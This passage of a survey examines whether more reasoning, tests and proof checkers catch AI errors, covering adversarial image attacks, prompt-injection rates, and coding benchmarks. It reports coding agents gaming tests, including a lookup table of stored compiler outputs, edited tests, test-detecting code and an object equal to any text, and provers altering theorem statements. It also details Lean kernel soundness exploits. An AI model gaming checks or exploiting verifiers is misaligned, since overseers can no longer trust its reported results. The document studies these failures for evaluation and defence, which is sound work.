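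McDonald and colleagues suggest that a model can apply a rule to an input only if it represents the input well enough to follow instructions about it. They hypothesize that extra computation protects a model more when its training data better reflects the components of the attacked input. For example, a model trained on altered images can combine that training with its general ability to follow instructions, even if it has never seen a particular instruction paired with such an image. Models that are already robust should therefore gain the most from extra computation.

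The experiment used three versions of LLaVA, which joins a language model to an image encoder, a network that turns pictures into numbers the language model can use. The versions differ in how much adversarial training they had, meaning training on inputs altered to cause errors. LLaVA-v1.5 had none, and FARE-LLaVA had a lightly retrained encoder. Delta2-LLaVA had large-scale adversarial training, both of its encoder and while learning to follow instructions about images. Under attack, the three models averaged 1.0, 20.1 and 61.5 respectively on four sets of captioning and question-answering tasks.

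In one experiment, an attacker with full access to the model adjusted an image step by step until the model gave a chosen wrong answer, such as "cube" for a football. As a defence, the researchers described the object correctly in the prompt and told the model to trust the description over the image. They repeated the description up to five times, which uses more computation but isn't really reasoning. In another experiment, the models classified the 200 images altered to mislead Bard, either directly or after writing a description.

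| Model (robustness) | Attack steps needed, no defence → five repeats | Altered images classified correctly, directly → with reasoning | Unaltered images, directly → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 (low) | 6.2 → 7.4 | 38.0% → 44.5% | 69.5% → 82.0% |
| FARE-LLaVA (medium) | 6.7 → 9.2 | 56.0% → 65.5% | 61.5% → 71.0% |
| Delta2-LLaVA (high) | 25.4 → 63.2 | 62.0% → 73.0% | 62.0% → 72.5% |

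The number of steps the attacks needed fits the hypothesis well. The defence made the most robust model far harder to attack and hardly helped the least robust one. FARE-LLaVA also benefited more, going from 18.8 steps to 27.2, when the attacker could change each pixel only a quarter as much, which kept the images closer to its training data.

The classification results are weaker evidence. Reasoning helped the two adversarially trained models about as much on altered images as on unaltered ones, while LLaVA-v1.5, which had no adversarial training, gained only half as much on the altered ones. But the test used 200 images, so the gap between the smallest and largest gains on altered images is only nine images. Larger size doesn't seem to make up for a lack of robustness. A 72-billion-parameter model and a 90-billion-parameter model, neither adversarially trained, gained 5 points and half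 a point on the altered images. Adversarial training also has a drawback, since LLaVA-v1.5 was the most accurate of the three on unaltered images.

The most direct test used InternVL 3.5 gpt-oss 20B, a model trained to reason at length. As released, it gained little from longer reasoning on the altered images. McDonald and colleagues then gave light adversarial training to its image encoder only, and with the language model unchanged, longer reasoning helped substantially. In one example, a picture of a weevil, the retrained model's reasoning mentioned the beetle's characteristic snout 28 times in 2,048 tokens. The original model's reasoning mentioned it four times and concluded that it was absent, and the model answered wrongly.

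However, models that are already more robust don't always benefit more from longer reasoning. Some versions of the encoder training put more weight on resisting attacks. The resulting models did better on altered images with almost no reasoning, but they gained less from reasoning for longer. McDonald and colleagues suggest that the training had already achieved most of the possible improvement.

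They also separated perception from reasoning by having each LLaVA model describe altered images in words and Claude 3.7 Sonnet classify them from the descriptions alone. One image showed an American coot, a dark water bird. LLaVA-v1.5 described a person swimming, and Claude chose "seashore" whether it reasoned a little or a lot. Delta2-LLaVA described a black bird, possibly a duck, and Claude chose the wrong bird with little reasoning and the right one with more. Across the whole set, extra reasoning gave no benefit when the descriptions came from LLaVA-v1.5.

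This explains much of the difference between OpenAI's text and image results. In the maths tests, the model could read both the rule and the attacker's text, and more reasoning made it more likely to apply the rule. In the coot example, the description no longer included the bird when the reasoning started. KataGo lost less often to the encirclement with more search, which can reach later positions that the network evaluates correctly. Reasoning about a fixed image provides no such new information unless the model can examine the image again in some other way.

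### Evidence from newer models

Most of the newer tests involve prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads while working for someone else. The benefit of extra reasoning is often small. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) describes a language model trained to attack OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra. Single attempts succeeded 19.4% of the time at low reasoning effort, 18.3% at medium and 17.6% at high. The researchers didn't retrain the attacker for each level, so an adaptive attack might narrow the gap.

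The effect can also differ between similar models. *Heads of Security* (2026) reports results against two Gemini models for three attackers trained against a different model. The best attacker succeeded 45% of the time against Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at low effort, but none succeeded more than 3% of the time at medium. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was more vulnerable to all three at medium effort than at low.

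In its February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic compares three of its models with and without extended reasoning. The table shows how often at least one of several adaptive attack attempts succeeded when the models had no additional safeguards.

| Setting and number of attempts | Sonnet 4.5, without → with reasoning | Opus 4.5, without → with reasoning | Opus 4.6, without → with reasoning |
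|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, 200 | 87.5% → 70.0% | 17.5% → 10.0% | 0% → 0% |
| Controlling a computer, 200 | 92.9% → 92.9% | 85.7% → 78.6% | 85.7% → 78.6% |
| Web browsing, 10 | 49.4% → 54.2% | 16.2% → 18.8% | 2.8% → 2.1% |

On a separate set of fixed attacks, reasoning made Opus 4.6 easier to attack. With 100 attempts, the success rate was 14.8% without reasoning and 21.7% with it. Anthropic couldn't find out why, because an outside company ran the test and kept the scenarios private.

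The differences between models are generally much larger than the effect of reasoning. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports another outside test, in which every model used extended reasoning. The chance of a successful attack within 15 attempts ranged from 1.0% for Fable 5.1 to 53% for the most vulnerable model. Some of this gap may come from the systems around the models, since separate classifiers passed some of Fable 5.1's requests to an older model. The results are compatible with McDonald and colleagues' hypothesis but don't test it, because the models differ in many other ways.

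Longer reasoning can make a model much more vulnerable to some attacks. Fortune (2025) reports on a study in which the attack success rate rose from 27% with minimal reasoning to 51% with reasoning of normal length and at least 80% with extended reasoning.

Some models reason in internal numerical states instead of writing out their steps. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) covers eight of these, and each lost at least 80% of its accuracy under attack. They were generally less robust than comparable models that reason in words.

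### Tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Extra reasoning can also cause errors when nobody is attacking. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) designed tasks on which accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer, an effect known as inverse scaling. In one task, the model has to count two fruits, an apple and an orange, from a prompt that also contains irrelevant statements about probability. Claude Opus 4 answered almost perfectly without reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as the researchers asked for more reasoning.

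On questions containing five distractions, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% in its shortest responses to 30% in its longest. The model determined its own response length in this test, and it may have written more because it was already confused. The same drop didn't appear when the researchers set the length.

Familiar wording caused errors too. One question gives the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. Models often began solving the famous birthday problem instead. OpenAI's o3 did better when the researchers added more distractions, apparently because these made the question look less like the famous problem. Anyone can trigger this blind spot deliberately, but ordinary tests would miss it, because longer reasoning didn't lower accuracy on standard arithmetic problems.

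Outside information can help when more reasoning doesn't. When Claude Opus 4 had to predict students' grades from their habits, longer reasoning made it rely less on hours of study, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. Showing it examples of real students and their grades largely corrected this.

The decline depends on the type of question. In *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026), models recognised that the available information didn't settle a question 77.1% of the time when they answered directly, but only 62.1% of the time with the longest reasoning. Their accuracy on answerable questions hardly changed. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested reasoning about other people's beliefs and found that longer reasoning did harm only on the more complex questions.

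The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that on many tasks accuracy rises with reasoning length at first and then falls. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) finds that six open models are 5.6 to 13.4 percentage points less accurate at the end of their reasoning than at its most accurate point. The true loss is probably somewhat smaller, because selecting the point with the highest measured accuracy exaggerates the peak (the optimiser's curse).

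*Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) shows that models often reach the right answer and then reason their way to a wrong one. Stopping at the first right answer would avoid this, but that requires a way to recognise a right answer. Training may be more practical. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) describes an audio model whose accuracy collapsed with longer reasoning. After training that rewarded the quality of the reasoning as well as the final answer, longer reasoning raised its accuracy to a peak of about 77%.

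## Do tests stop coding agents from delivering wrong programs?

A coding agent is a language model that can edit files and run commands. Someone gives it a bug report or a description of a program, and it works roughly as follows:

1. It reads the request and any existing code, then writes a first version.
2. It runs the tests it can see. People may have supplied these, or the agent may write its own.
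3. It reads the error messages and changes the code.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the tests pass or its budget runs out.

Some systems add an outer search that keeps several versions of the program and selects which to develop further, usually by how many visible tests each passes.

Running the code is a good way to catch several kinds of error. A syntax error prevents the program from starting. A crash, or a call to a function that the model invented, produces an error message as soon as a test reaches that line, and the message usually shows where the problem is.

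But a test has to run the faulty line with an input that triggers the error. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, give an example from the web framework Django. Agents had to pass a database password to another program in a form that allows only text. The project's test tried only a text password, so 25 patches passed although they fail when the password is a number. (A patch is a set of changes to existing code.)

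Yu and colleagues also examined 100 patches that had passed a project's original tests but failed stricter ones. The logic was wrong in 47, and another 35 fixed the main case but overlooked others. Simple slips, such as mismatched types and off-by-one errors, accounted for only 14. Since the sample contains only errors that the original tests missed, it doesn't show which errors agents make overall.

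### When the tests are machine-written

A new bug often has no test yet, so the agent first writes one that reproduces it. If the agent misunderstood the bug report, the test and the repair can contain the same misunderstanding.

*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews an experiment on 449 tasks in which agents repaired their code against machine-written tests. The researchers then checked the patches with tests they had withheld.

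| Model | First versions that passed the visible tests | Of these, failed the withheld tests | Passed the visible tests after repair | Of these, failed the withheld tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 229 | 50 (21.8%) | 251 | 64 (25.5%) |
| GPT-4o | 176 | 58 (33.0%) | 198 | 71 (35.9%) |

Repair raised the number of patches that passed the visible tests by 22 each for Claude and GPT-4o. But the number that also passed the withheld tests rose by only eight for Claude and nine for GPT-4o, so most of the apparent gain was false. Even when the agents could see the project's real test for the bug, some patches passed it but broke something else.

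This problem is older than language models. GenProg, an early system, repaired programs by trying out variations of them. When its task was to sort a list, it returned an empty one, because the test checked only whether the output was in order (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026, *EvilGenie*). In two other early systems, wrong patches that passed the tests outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. Wu and colleagues report that those systems could find fewer correct repairs when they searched a larger set of patches, because they stopped at an early patch that passed.

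### SpecBench: features that work alone but not together

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write 30 larger programs, each from a specification and some starter code. The reference solutions range from about 1,500 lines for a parser of the JSON data format to about 110,000 lines for an operating system kernel.

Each task has two sets of tests. The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the agent can run them as it works. The held-out tests combine those features in ways that the specification requires. There are 59 visible and 93 held-out tests per task on average. The measure is the gap between the two pass rates:

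Δ = (share of visible tests passed) − (share of held-out tests passed)

One task is to build a database that answers queries written in SQL. Suppose one table lists employees with their salaries and department numbers, and another gives each department's name. A query to find the departments with an average salary above 50,000 must combine several features. JOIN matches employees to departments, GROUP BY collects the rows for each department name, and HAVING keeps the groups whose average is high enough.

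An agent can pass the visible tests by writing separate code for each feature. But in many of the databases, the grouping code couldn't find columns that a join had added, such as the department's name in this example. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones.

Zhao and colleagues ran about 2,000 experiments with OpenAI's Codex (using GPT-5.2-Codex), Anthropic's Claude Code (using Opus 4.6) and the open-source OpenCode (using several other models). Nearly all runs scored close to full marks on the visible tests, but scores on the held-out tests varied widely. The 90th-percentile gap between the two scores, which the worst tenth of runs exceeded, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference solution. The largest gap was 21 points on programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points on those over 25,000.

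Models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, had smaller gaps, but even the highest-scoring model still had a gap. MMLU is only a rough guide to programming ability, and newer models may have smaller gaps.

### Does more searching help?

Zhao and colleagues combined the agents with three kinds of outer search:

- *Linear* search improves one version step by step and returns the last one.
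- *Autoresearch* also works step by step, but keeps the version with the best visible score so far.
- *AIDE* builds a tree of versions. At each step it picks a promising one, judged by visible score, and has the agent debug it, improve it or start a new draft.

None of the three was consistently best. Claude Code had gaps of 43 to 48 points with all of them. Codex did best on the held-out tests with AIDE and had its largest gap with Autoresearch. OpenCode had its largest gap with AIDE.

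Longer searches didn't close the gap either. For Codex and Claude Code, the typical gap widened late in the search, and the worst cases often got worse too. The typical gap also widened under linear search, which doesn't choose between versions by their scores, so selection can't fully explain the increase. An agent responding to one failed test may add a special fix for that feature and leave the program's structure as bad as before.

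In one case, though, selection clearly made the result worse. Codex was writing a compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions. An early version was a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. For a later version, Codex ran the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. This version looked up each program in the table and printed the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones, and AIDE chose it over the real compiler.

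The same team saw a similar pattern in an earlier experiment, where agents tried to speed up small programs for graphics processors. The visible score measured each program's speed on its own, and the hidden score measured whether the program sped up the training of a whole model. The success rate on the visible score was 26.4 points higher than on the hidden one after 10 steps, and 57.8 points higher after 100 steps.

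An obvious remedy is to show the agent some tests that combine features. On the SQL task this cut the gap from 35 points to 9, but that task has only 11 held-out tests, so each counts for about nine points. On the C compiler the gap grew by 25 points, and on several other tasks it barely changed. Zhao and colleagues suggest that these tests help when the agent could have built the combination but had no reason to, and don't help when the combination is too hard for it.

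### What the gap measures

Zhao and colleagues treat the gap as a measure of reward hacking, meaning the agent scores well on a check without doing what the check was meant to measure. The lookup table fits that description. But when they read the programs, they found few deliberate exploits. Most failures were features that didn't work together or cases the agent had overlooked.

Ordinary errors would also produce a gap, without any exploitation. Suppose a program handles each of three features correctly 90% of the time, and the errors are independent. It would pass 90% of the tests of single features but only 73% of the tests that need all three, a gap of 17 points. This may also be why weaker models had larger gaps.

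A small gap doesn't necessarily mean that a program works, since one that doesn't work at all fails both sets of tests and has a gap of zero. The gap is also only loosely related to program size, which accounts for about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

A gap can also come from the tests themselves. In a separate project, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 186,000-line C compiler using a well-known collection of more than 900 test programs, all of which the compiler handles correctly. On SpecBench, the compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Nearly all the failures were invalid programs that it should have rejected, such as ones that passed three arguments to a function that takes two. The collection contained only valid programs, so the project's tests never required the compiler to reject an invalid one. Even the 83.3% is inflated, because half of the held-out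 tests came from that same collection.

It makes little difference to whoever receives the program whether the agent exploited the tests or just wasn't good enough, because the test report doesn't show the fault in either case. But the remedy depends on the cause, since instructions not to cheat won't help an agent that can't make the features work together.

### Wrong patches that pass SWE-bench

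SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real bug reports and feature requests that experienced programmers checked for fairness. Agents never see the tests used to grade their patches, so they can't fit the patches to those tests. Wrong patches can still pass if the tests check too little.

Yu and colleagues used a language model to write stricter tests in two stages. It first wrote tests for lines near the official fix that the existing tests never ran. It then wrote plausible but wrong patches that still passed, and added tests to catch them. The 30 highest-ranked systems had produced 11,041 patches that passed the original tests, and 2,184 of these (19.8%) failed the new ones. The top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth.

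A newer audit found a larger drop. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) took the patches by Claude Opus 4.8 that had passed the tests and had another model search for inputs on which each patch behaved differently from the official fix. Counting every such difference as an error lowered the score from 85.0% to 58.2%, so nearly a third of the passing patches differed from the official fix on at least one input.

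But a patch can differ from the official fix without being wrong. Wu and colleagues describe an earlier audit, PatchDiff, in which people inspected 77 patches with suspicious differences. They judged 22 wrong and four right, and couldn't decide about the other 51. Bug reports often omit what should happen in unusual cases, so some of the patches that failed the newer audit may be acceptable.

### Tests that reject correct programs

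It is hard to make tests stricter without also rejecting correct programs. Yu and colleagues had to correct their new tests by hand for 53 of the 500 tasks, because the first version required details specific to the official fix.

The original tests had the same fault. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers reviewed 138 tasks that the company's o3 model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. One test requires a function named "get_annotation", which the bug report never mentions, so a correct patch that uses a different name fails.

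Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to pass. In one, the tests required a setting that the task description didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from the software's release notes. A high score on tests this strict may partly reflect what a model has memorised.

OpenAI then recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. The best models had reached 80.3% by then. Since only roughly 70% of the tasks are sound, at least ten points of that score must have come from broken ones. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) describes a corrected version of the benchmark that revises 102 tasks, 75 of them because the tests were too narrow.

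The audits give different impressions of whether overly strict or weak tests are more common, partly because they started from different evidence. OpenAI's review of SWE-bench Verified began with tasks that a model often failed, which are likely to include overly strict tests, while Yu and colleagues began with patches that had passed, which can reveal only weak tests. On SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI's reviewers named weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of tasks, but Yu and colleagues' stricter tests lowered scores by an average of 16.5 points on a sample of 150 tasks from the same benchmark.

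Even carefully built verifiers have the same problems. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) asked agents to get ten defunct pieces of scientific software running again and to write 13 engineering programs from specifications. The researchers found 28 defects in their own hidden verifiers, of which 24 rejected correct work and two accepted wrong work. In all but one case, they had at first blamed the model.

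They solved every case with the method the specification prescribed, measured the error, and found four tests that required more accuracy than the method could deliver. They found another defect when three models produced identical currency figures that contradicted the reference answer, which used a scale factor the specification never defined. But agreement between models shows only that something needs checking. In another case, four models agreed on a different number from the reference, and the reference was right.

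The more serious of the two false positives was in a task on simulating fluid flow. A real solver divides space into a grid and calculates the flow step by step. One 134-line program had no grid. It copied formulas for the answers from the specification and reported that a key measure of error was zero. The verifier accepted that figure without checking it. The program had failed at first, but only because it gave one of its outputs the wrong name. When Liu and colleagues corrected the name, the program passed every check. They now recommend that verifiers recalculate such figures from the program's output.

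The ratio of 24 to two probably understates the false positives. When a good model fails a task, someone is likely to look into it, but few people investigate a pass.

### What agents do when a test is wrong

In resampling, when a faulty test rejects a correct program, the system only has to draw another sample. In an agent's loop, the rejection can do more harm, because the agent may change the correct program until it passes the faulty test.

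*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) tested this by altering the tests in existing benchmarks so that they contradicted the task. For instance, a test might require a function to return 3 where the description implies 2. The agents could see and edit the tests, but were told to leave them alone and to stop and report any that were wrong. No correct program can pass, so the pass rate measures how often an agent prioritized passing the tests over following the task.

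GPT-5 passed 76% of the altered SWE-bench tasks when one expected result was wrong, and 54% when the tests contradicted each other. On short contest problems with one wrong expected result, it passed only 2.9%. Some agents edited the tests despite instructions not to. Others wrote code that recognised the test, or that counted how often the test had called it and changed its answer based on the count. GPT-5 once created an object that counted as equal to any text, so that two contradictory tests would both pass.

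Letting agents submit several times with feedback raised the average pass rate across the models from 80% to 83% on normal SWE-bench tasks and from 33% to 38% on the contradictory ones.

These were models from 2025, and an impossible task is an extreme case. Gabor and colleagues point out that correcting a wrong test may be what a user wants. They used 154 hard contest problems, nearly all solvable, and also let agents view and edit the tests. In nine problems, the tests contained errors or accepted only one of several valid answers.

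| Agent | Stored answers or altered tests, 145 sound problems | Partial solution aimed at the tests, 145 sound problems | Stored answers, 9 faulty problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5) | 0.7% | 0.7% | 4 of 9 |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | 2.1% | 20.7% | 3 of 9 |
| Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.7% | 0% | 2 of 9 |

Nine problems are too few to compare the agents, but all three stored answers far more often when the tests were faulty. Gabor and colleagues ran a separate comparison that included newer models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They found no clear overall trend over time, although the rates fell among Anthropic's reasoning models.

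The researchers also held back up to ten tests per problem. On the sound problems, no program with stored answers passed both the visible and the held-out tests, but three of Claude's partial solutions did. The held-out tests came from the same collection as the visible ones, so they omitted some of the same cases.

Hiding the tests from agents reduced the pass rate on Zhong and colleagues' impossible tasks almost to zero, but agents then did worse on the normal tasks. Making the tests read-only lowered performance on the normal tasks less. It stopped agents from editing the tests, which was the Claude models' main way of passing the impossible tasks, but agents could still write code that detected the tests.

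Instructions made a large difference on the contest problems. When the tests contradicted each other, GPT-5 passed 92% of them with a loosely worded prompt and 1% when the prompt told it to stop if a test was wrong. On the SWE-bench tasks, stricter wording only reduced its pass rate from 66% to 54%. Letting the agent hand the task back to a person worked much better there, cutting GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but it had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

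A second language model can also review the code. In Gabor and colleagues' study, GPT-5 raised one false alarm on the sound problems and missed no known case, though nobody checked every program it approved. On the altered SWE-bench tasks, Zhong and colleagues' judging models caught only 42% to 65% of the cases. One task was to make Django prefer a new setting over an outdated one, but the altered test required the reverse. Claude Opus 4.1 followed the test and gave backward compatibility as the reason, which the judging model accepted.

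## Can a wrong proof get past a proof checker?

A proof can cover all of a program's inputs, while a test suite tries only some of them. A proof checker is therefore the strongest kind of wrapper, and the learned prover inside it can guess freely. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (May 2026) used AI provers to verify cryptographic code. They concluded that "AI output cannot compromise soundness", since Lean's kernel checked every proof.

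Between July and September 2026, people working with AI models found five separate ways to make Lean's kernel accept a proof of a false statement. Lean's developers have fixed all five, one of them within an hour of the report, and no major result is known to have depended on them.

### From a guess to a theorem

Suppose a prover has to show that a + b = b + a for all natural numbers a and b. It writes a Lean file with the statement and a tactic, a command that makes Lean look for a proof or part of one. The tactic `exact?`, for instance, searches Lean's library, finds the lemma `Nat.add_comm` and builds the proof term `fun a b => Nat.add_comm a b`.

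A proof term is a complete proof written as a single expression. In Lean every expression has a type, and a statement is itself a type. The kernel works out the type of the proof term and compares it with the statement. If the tactic had picked a lemma about (a + b) + c instead, the types wouldn't match and the kernel would reject the term. Finally, a script reads Lean's output and records the theorem as proved.

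The trusted base is everything that has to be correct for that record to mean what it says.

| Stage | What it produces | Is it in the trusted base? |
|---|---|---|
| Prover | A Lean file with a statement and tactics | Not for the proof, but yes for the statement if the prover can change it |
| Tactic | Pieces of proof | No, unless it interferes with the program it runs in |
| Proof term | The complete proof | No, since this is what the kernel checks |
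| Kernel | A verdict on the proof term | Yes, along with the software it runs on |
| Reporting script | A list of proved theorems | Yes |

Tactics can be long, complicated programs, and they sometimes have bugs. Lean's release notes for August 2026 describe a bug in a tactic called `grind` that could make it treat one value as two different ones. In one case, `grind` built a wrong proof, and the kernel rejected it, as intended.

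The kernel also depends on outside code. It runs on Lean's runtime, which manages memory, and can use a library called GMP to calculate with very large numbers. Lean no longer builds with GMP versions before 6.3.0, because bugs in them could, in rare cases, make Lean accept wrong results.

### Scoring without a proof

The easiest mistakes to exploit are in the last stage, the script. In 2025, a bug involving the tactic `apply?` gave the prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2 credit for theorems it hadn't proved. This tactic suggests lemmas that might help. If none of them finishes the proof, it fills the gap with `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Lean normally warns about the placeholder, but this time the warning didn't appear, so the scoring script counted the theorem as proved. The kernel worked correctly. It treats `sorry` as an extra axiom, so listing the axioms behind each theorem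 would have revealed the gap.

A prover can also change what the script checks. During training, LongCat-Flash-Prover (2026) altered the statement it was supposed to prove, ended the file early so that Lean never reached the unproved part, or added axioms of its own. A subtler trick, which Rute (2025) mentioned in a discussion among Lean users, is to put inconsistent variables before the theorem. If one of them assumes that 0 = 1, the theorem becomes trivial, though its own line in the file is unchanged. He thought such tricks were rare then but might become more common.

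Checking the axioms catches many of these cases. Lean's `#print axioms` command lists the axioms a theorem depends on, which should normally be no more than the usual three. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) gives an example from a security company's code review with GPT-5.6. A function that cuts a piece out of a text had a logical definition and a compiled version that disagreed. If the piece starts extremely far beyond the end of the text, the logical definition returns an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole text. The company used a tactic called `native_decide`, which accepts the result of compiled code, to prove that the same piece was both empty and not empty. Any statement can be proved from that contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

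`native_decide` adds the compiler to the trusted base, as the list of axioms showed, so the kernel wasn't at fault here. But the list hasn't always been reliable. Carneiro (2023), in *soundness bug*, used a function that reads a random byte, so it can return a different answer each time. Lean evaluated it once as false and once as true, which gave a contradiction, and `#print axioms` listed no axioms. The proof worked only about one time in four, but anyone could rerun it until it passed.

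### Why comparator exports the proof as text

A Lean file can contain metaprograms, which are programs that run while Lean processes the file. Tactics are the usual example. Metaprograms run in the same process as the kernel, so a malicious one can corrupt the objects that the kernel is about to check.

Hanson (2026), in *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit*, used a metaprogram to create a natural number that was malformed in memory. The kernel's built-in code for fast arithmetic gave contradictory answers when it compared this number with an ordinary one. The result was a short bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that depended on a single standard axiom and passed two checking tools, lean4checker and SafeVerify.

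It didn't fool comparator, a tool from Lean's developers for checking proofs by people or programs that might be cheating. Comparator works roughly as follows:

1. The user writes the theorem in a separate file, with `sorry` in place of the proof, and decides which axioms to allow.
2. Comparator processes the prover's file in a sandbox, which blocks network access and restricts which files it can touch.
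3. It exports the resulting definitions, statements and proof terms as text.
4. It reads the text back in, compares the statement with the user's version, checks the axioms, and has the kernel check the proof.

The first and last steps prevent a prover from altering the statement or adding axioms. The export removes anything that can't be written down. Hanson's malformed number became an ordinary 4,294,967,296 when exported, and the proof no longer worked. Henrik Böving, one of comparator's developers, said in the same discussion that everyday Lean assumes a well-meaning user and takes shortcuts for speed. He doubted that its developers could ever fully protect it against a hostile user, so comparator treats the prover's files as hostile. Lean's public leaderboard for AI provers uses comparator to verify every solution.

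### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

Exporting the proof doesn't help if the kernel itself accepts an invalid step. In 2026, AI-assisted searches found such bugs in Lean and in Rocq, an older proof assistant. Lean 4.32.1, released on 22 July, fixed a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Lean (2026), exploiting the bug required a malicious metaprogram running alongside the kernel, and a program in that position already had more direct ways to get a false proof accepted. The bug didn't affect Comparator.

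Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. According to the conjecture, any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. Nobody has proved or disproved this. Kumar's file contained no `sorry`, and Lean's kernel accepted the proof and reported no axioms. The independent checker nanoda accepted it too.

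On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan traced the proof to a kernel bug and reduced it to a short proof of False, the statement that by definition has no proof. The developers had a fix ready an hour after the report, according to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* (2026), on the website of Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura. The Lean (2026) notes for version 4.32.2, which contains the fix, are also dated 28 July.

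The bug was in the kernel's code for nested inductive types. An inductive type is a data type defined by the ways of building its values. For example, a tree could be either a leaf or a node that holds a list of smaller trees. The tree type is nested inside the list type, so the kernel generates an auxiliary type for lists of trees. Some outer types take a parameter that none of their values use, called a phantom parameter. When generating the auxiliary type, the kernel dropped phantom parameters before checking them, so an attacker could put a meaningless expression in one.

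Lean's frontend, the part that reads ordinary files, does check these parameters, so a metaprogram had to send the definition straight to the kernel to exploit the bug. A security researcher then published his own version of the exploit, which proves that 0 = 1. In his advisory, *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, Brossard (2026) explains that his version also uses two expressions with the same hash, a number the kernel relies on when comparing expressions. The kernel ended up treating a value of one type as if it had another type.

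Unlike Hanson's malformed number, the meaningless expression could be written out as text, so it survived the export and could get through comparator.

Nanoda did check the phantom parameter, but it had an unrelated bug. A projection is an expression that takes one component out of a structured object, and nanoda didn't verify that the object was of the kind the projection named. Kumar's proof put such a projection where Lean's kernel didn't check. Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug about a week before Gopinathan's report, after Jeremy Chen reported it, so the proof passed only the older version of nanoda.

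It isn't clear how an AI-assisted proof came to combine two unrelated bugs so soon after the first became public. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the model had seen the nanoda report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested that models strong enough to find such bugs had only just become available.

The false proof didn't mislead many people for long. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the proof as a tongue-in-cheek part of the launch of Kumar's company, which uses a different checker. Anyone who reviewed the proof, including Claude, could find the cheat. The post proposes a bet that within a year some false proof will survive review by both people and AI. Such a proof would need a better hidden exploit and a theorem less suspicious than a sudden answer to a famous problem.

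### More bugs in August and September

Version 4.33.0, released on 10 August, contained 12 changes to the kernel. Some fixed further soundness bugs, and others added precautions. Besides the Collatz bug, only one of the soundness bugs affected users of comparator.

In September, the release notes for Lean 4.34.0 described three more ways to prove False. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found all three with the company's internal models.

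The first involved stored comparisons. The kernel often has to check whether two expressions are equal, and it stored the pairs it had found equal. If A equalled B and B equalled C, it also treated A and C as equal. But the kernel's equality test is incomplete and doesn't always find A and C equal when it compares them directly, so the result could depend on earlier comparisons. An OpenAI agent turned this into two exploits.

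Another bug appeared when the kernel couldn't determine whether an expression was a proposition. The kernel should have rejected the expression, but it treated it as a non-proposition and skipped a safeguard. The last bug was in the runtime. Lean counts the references to each object in memory, and on a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, an attacker could make the counter overflow and corrupt the object.

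The table compares the official kernel with nanoda, which is written in Rust, and lean4lean, which is written in Lean.

| Bug | Official kernel | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom parameters (the Collatz proof) | Accepted the false proof | Only an older version accepted it, because of a separate bug | Affected |
| Stored comparisons | Accepted | Rejected | Not reported |
| Undetermined propositions | Accepted | Accepted | Believed unaffected |
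| Reference counter | Accepted | Unaffected | Runs on the same runtime, but no exploit reported |

All three September bugs need a deliberately constructed input, so a prover that just makes mistakes is very unlikely to trigger one. They matter when the proof comes from a source that may be trying to cheat, such as a model rewarded for getting proofs accepted.

### More kernels or a smaller one?

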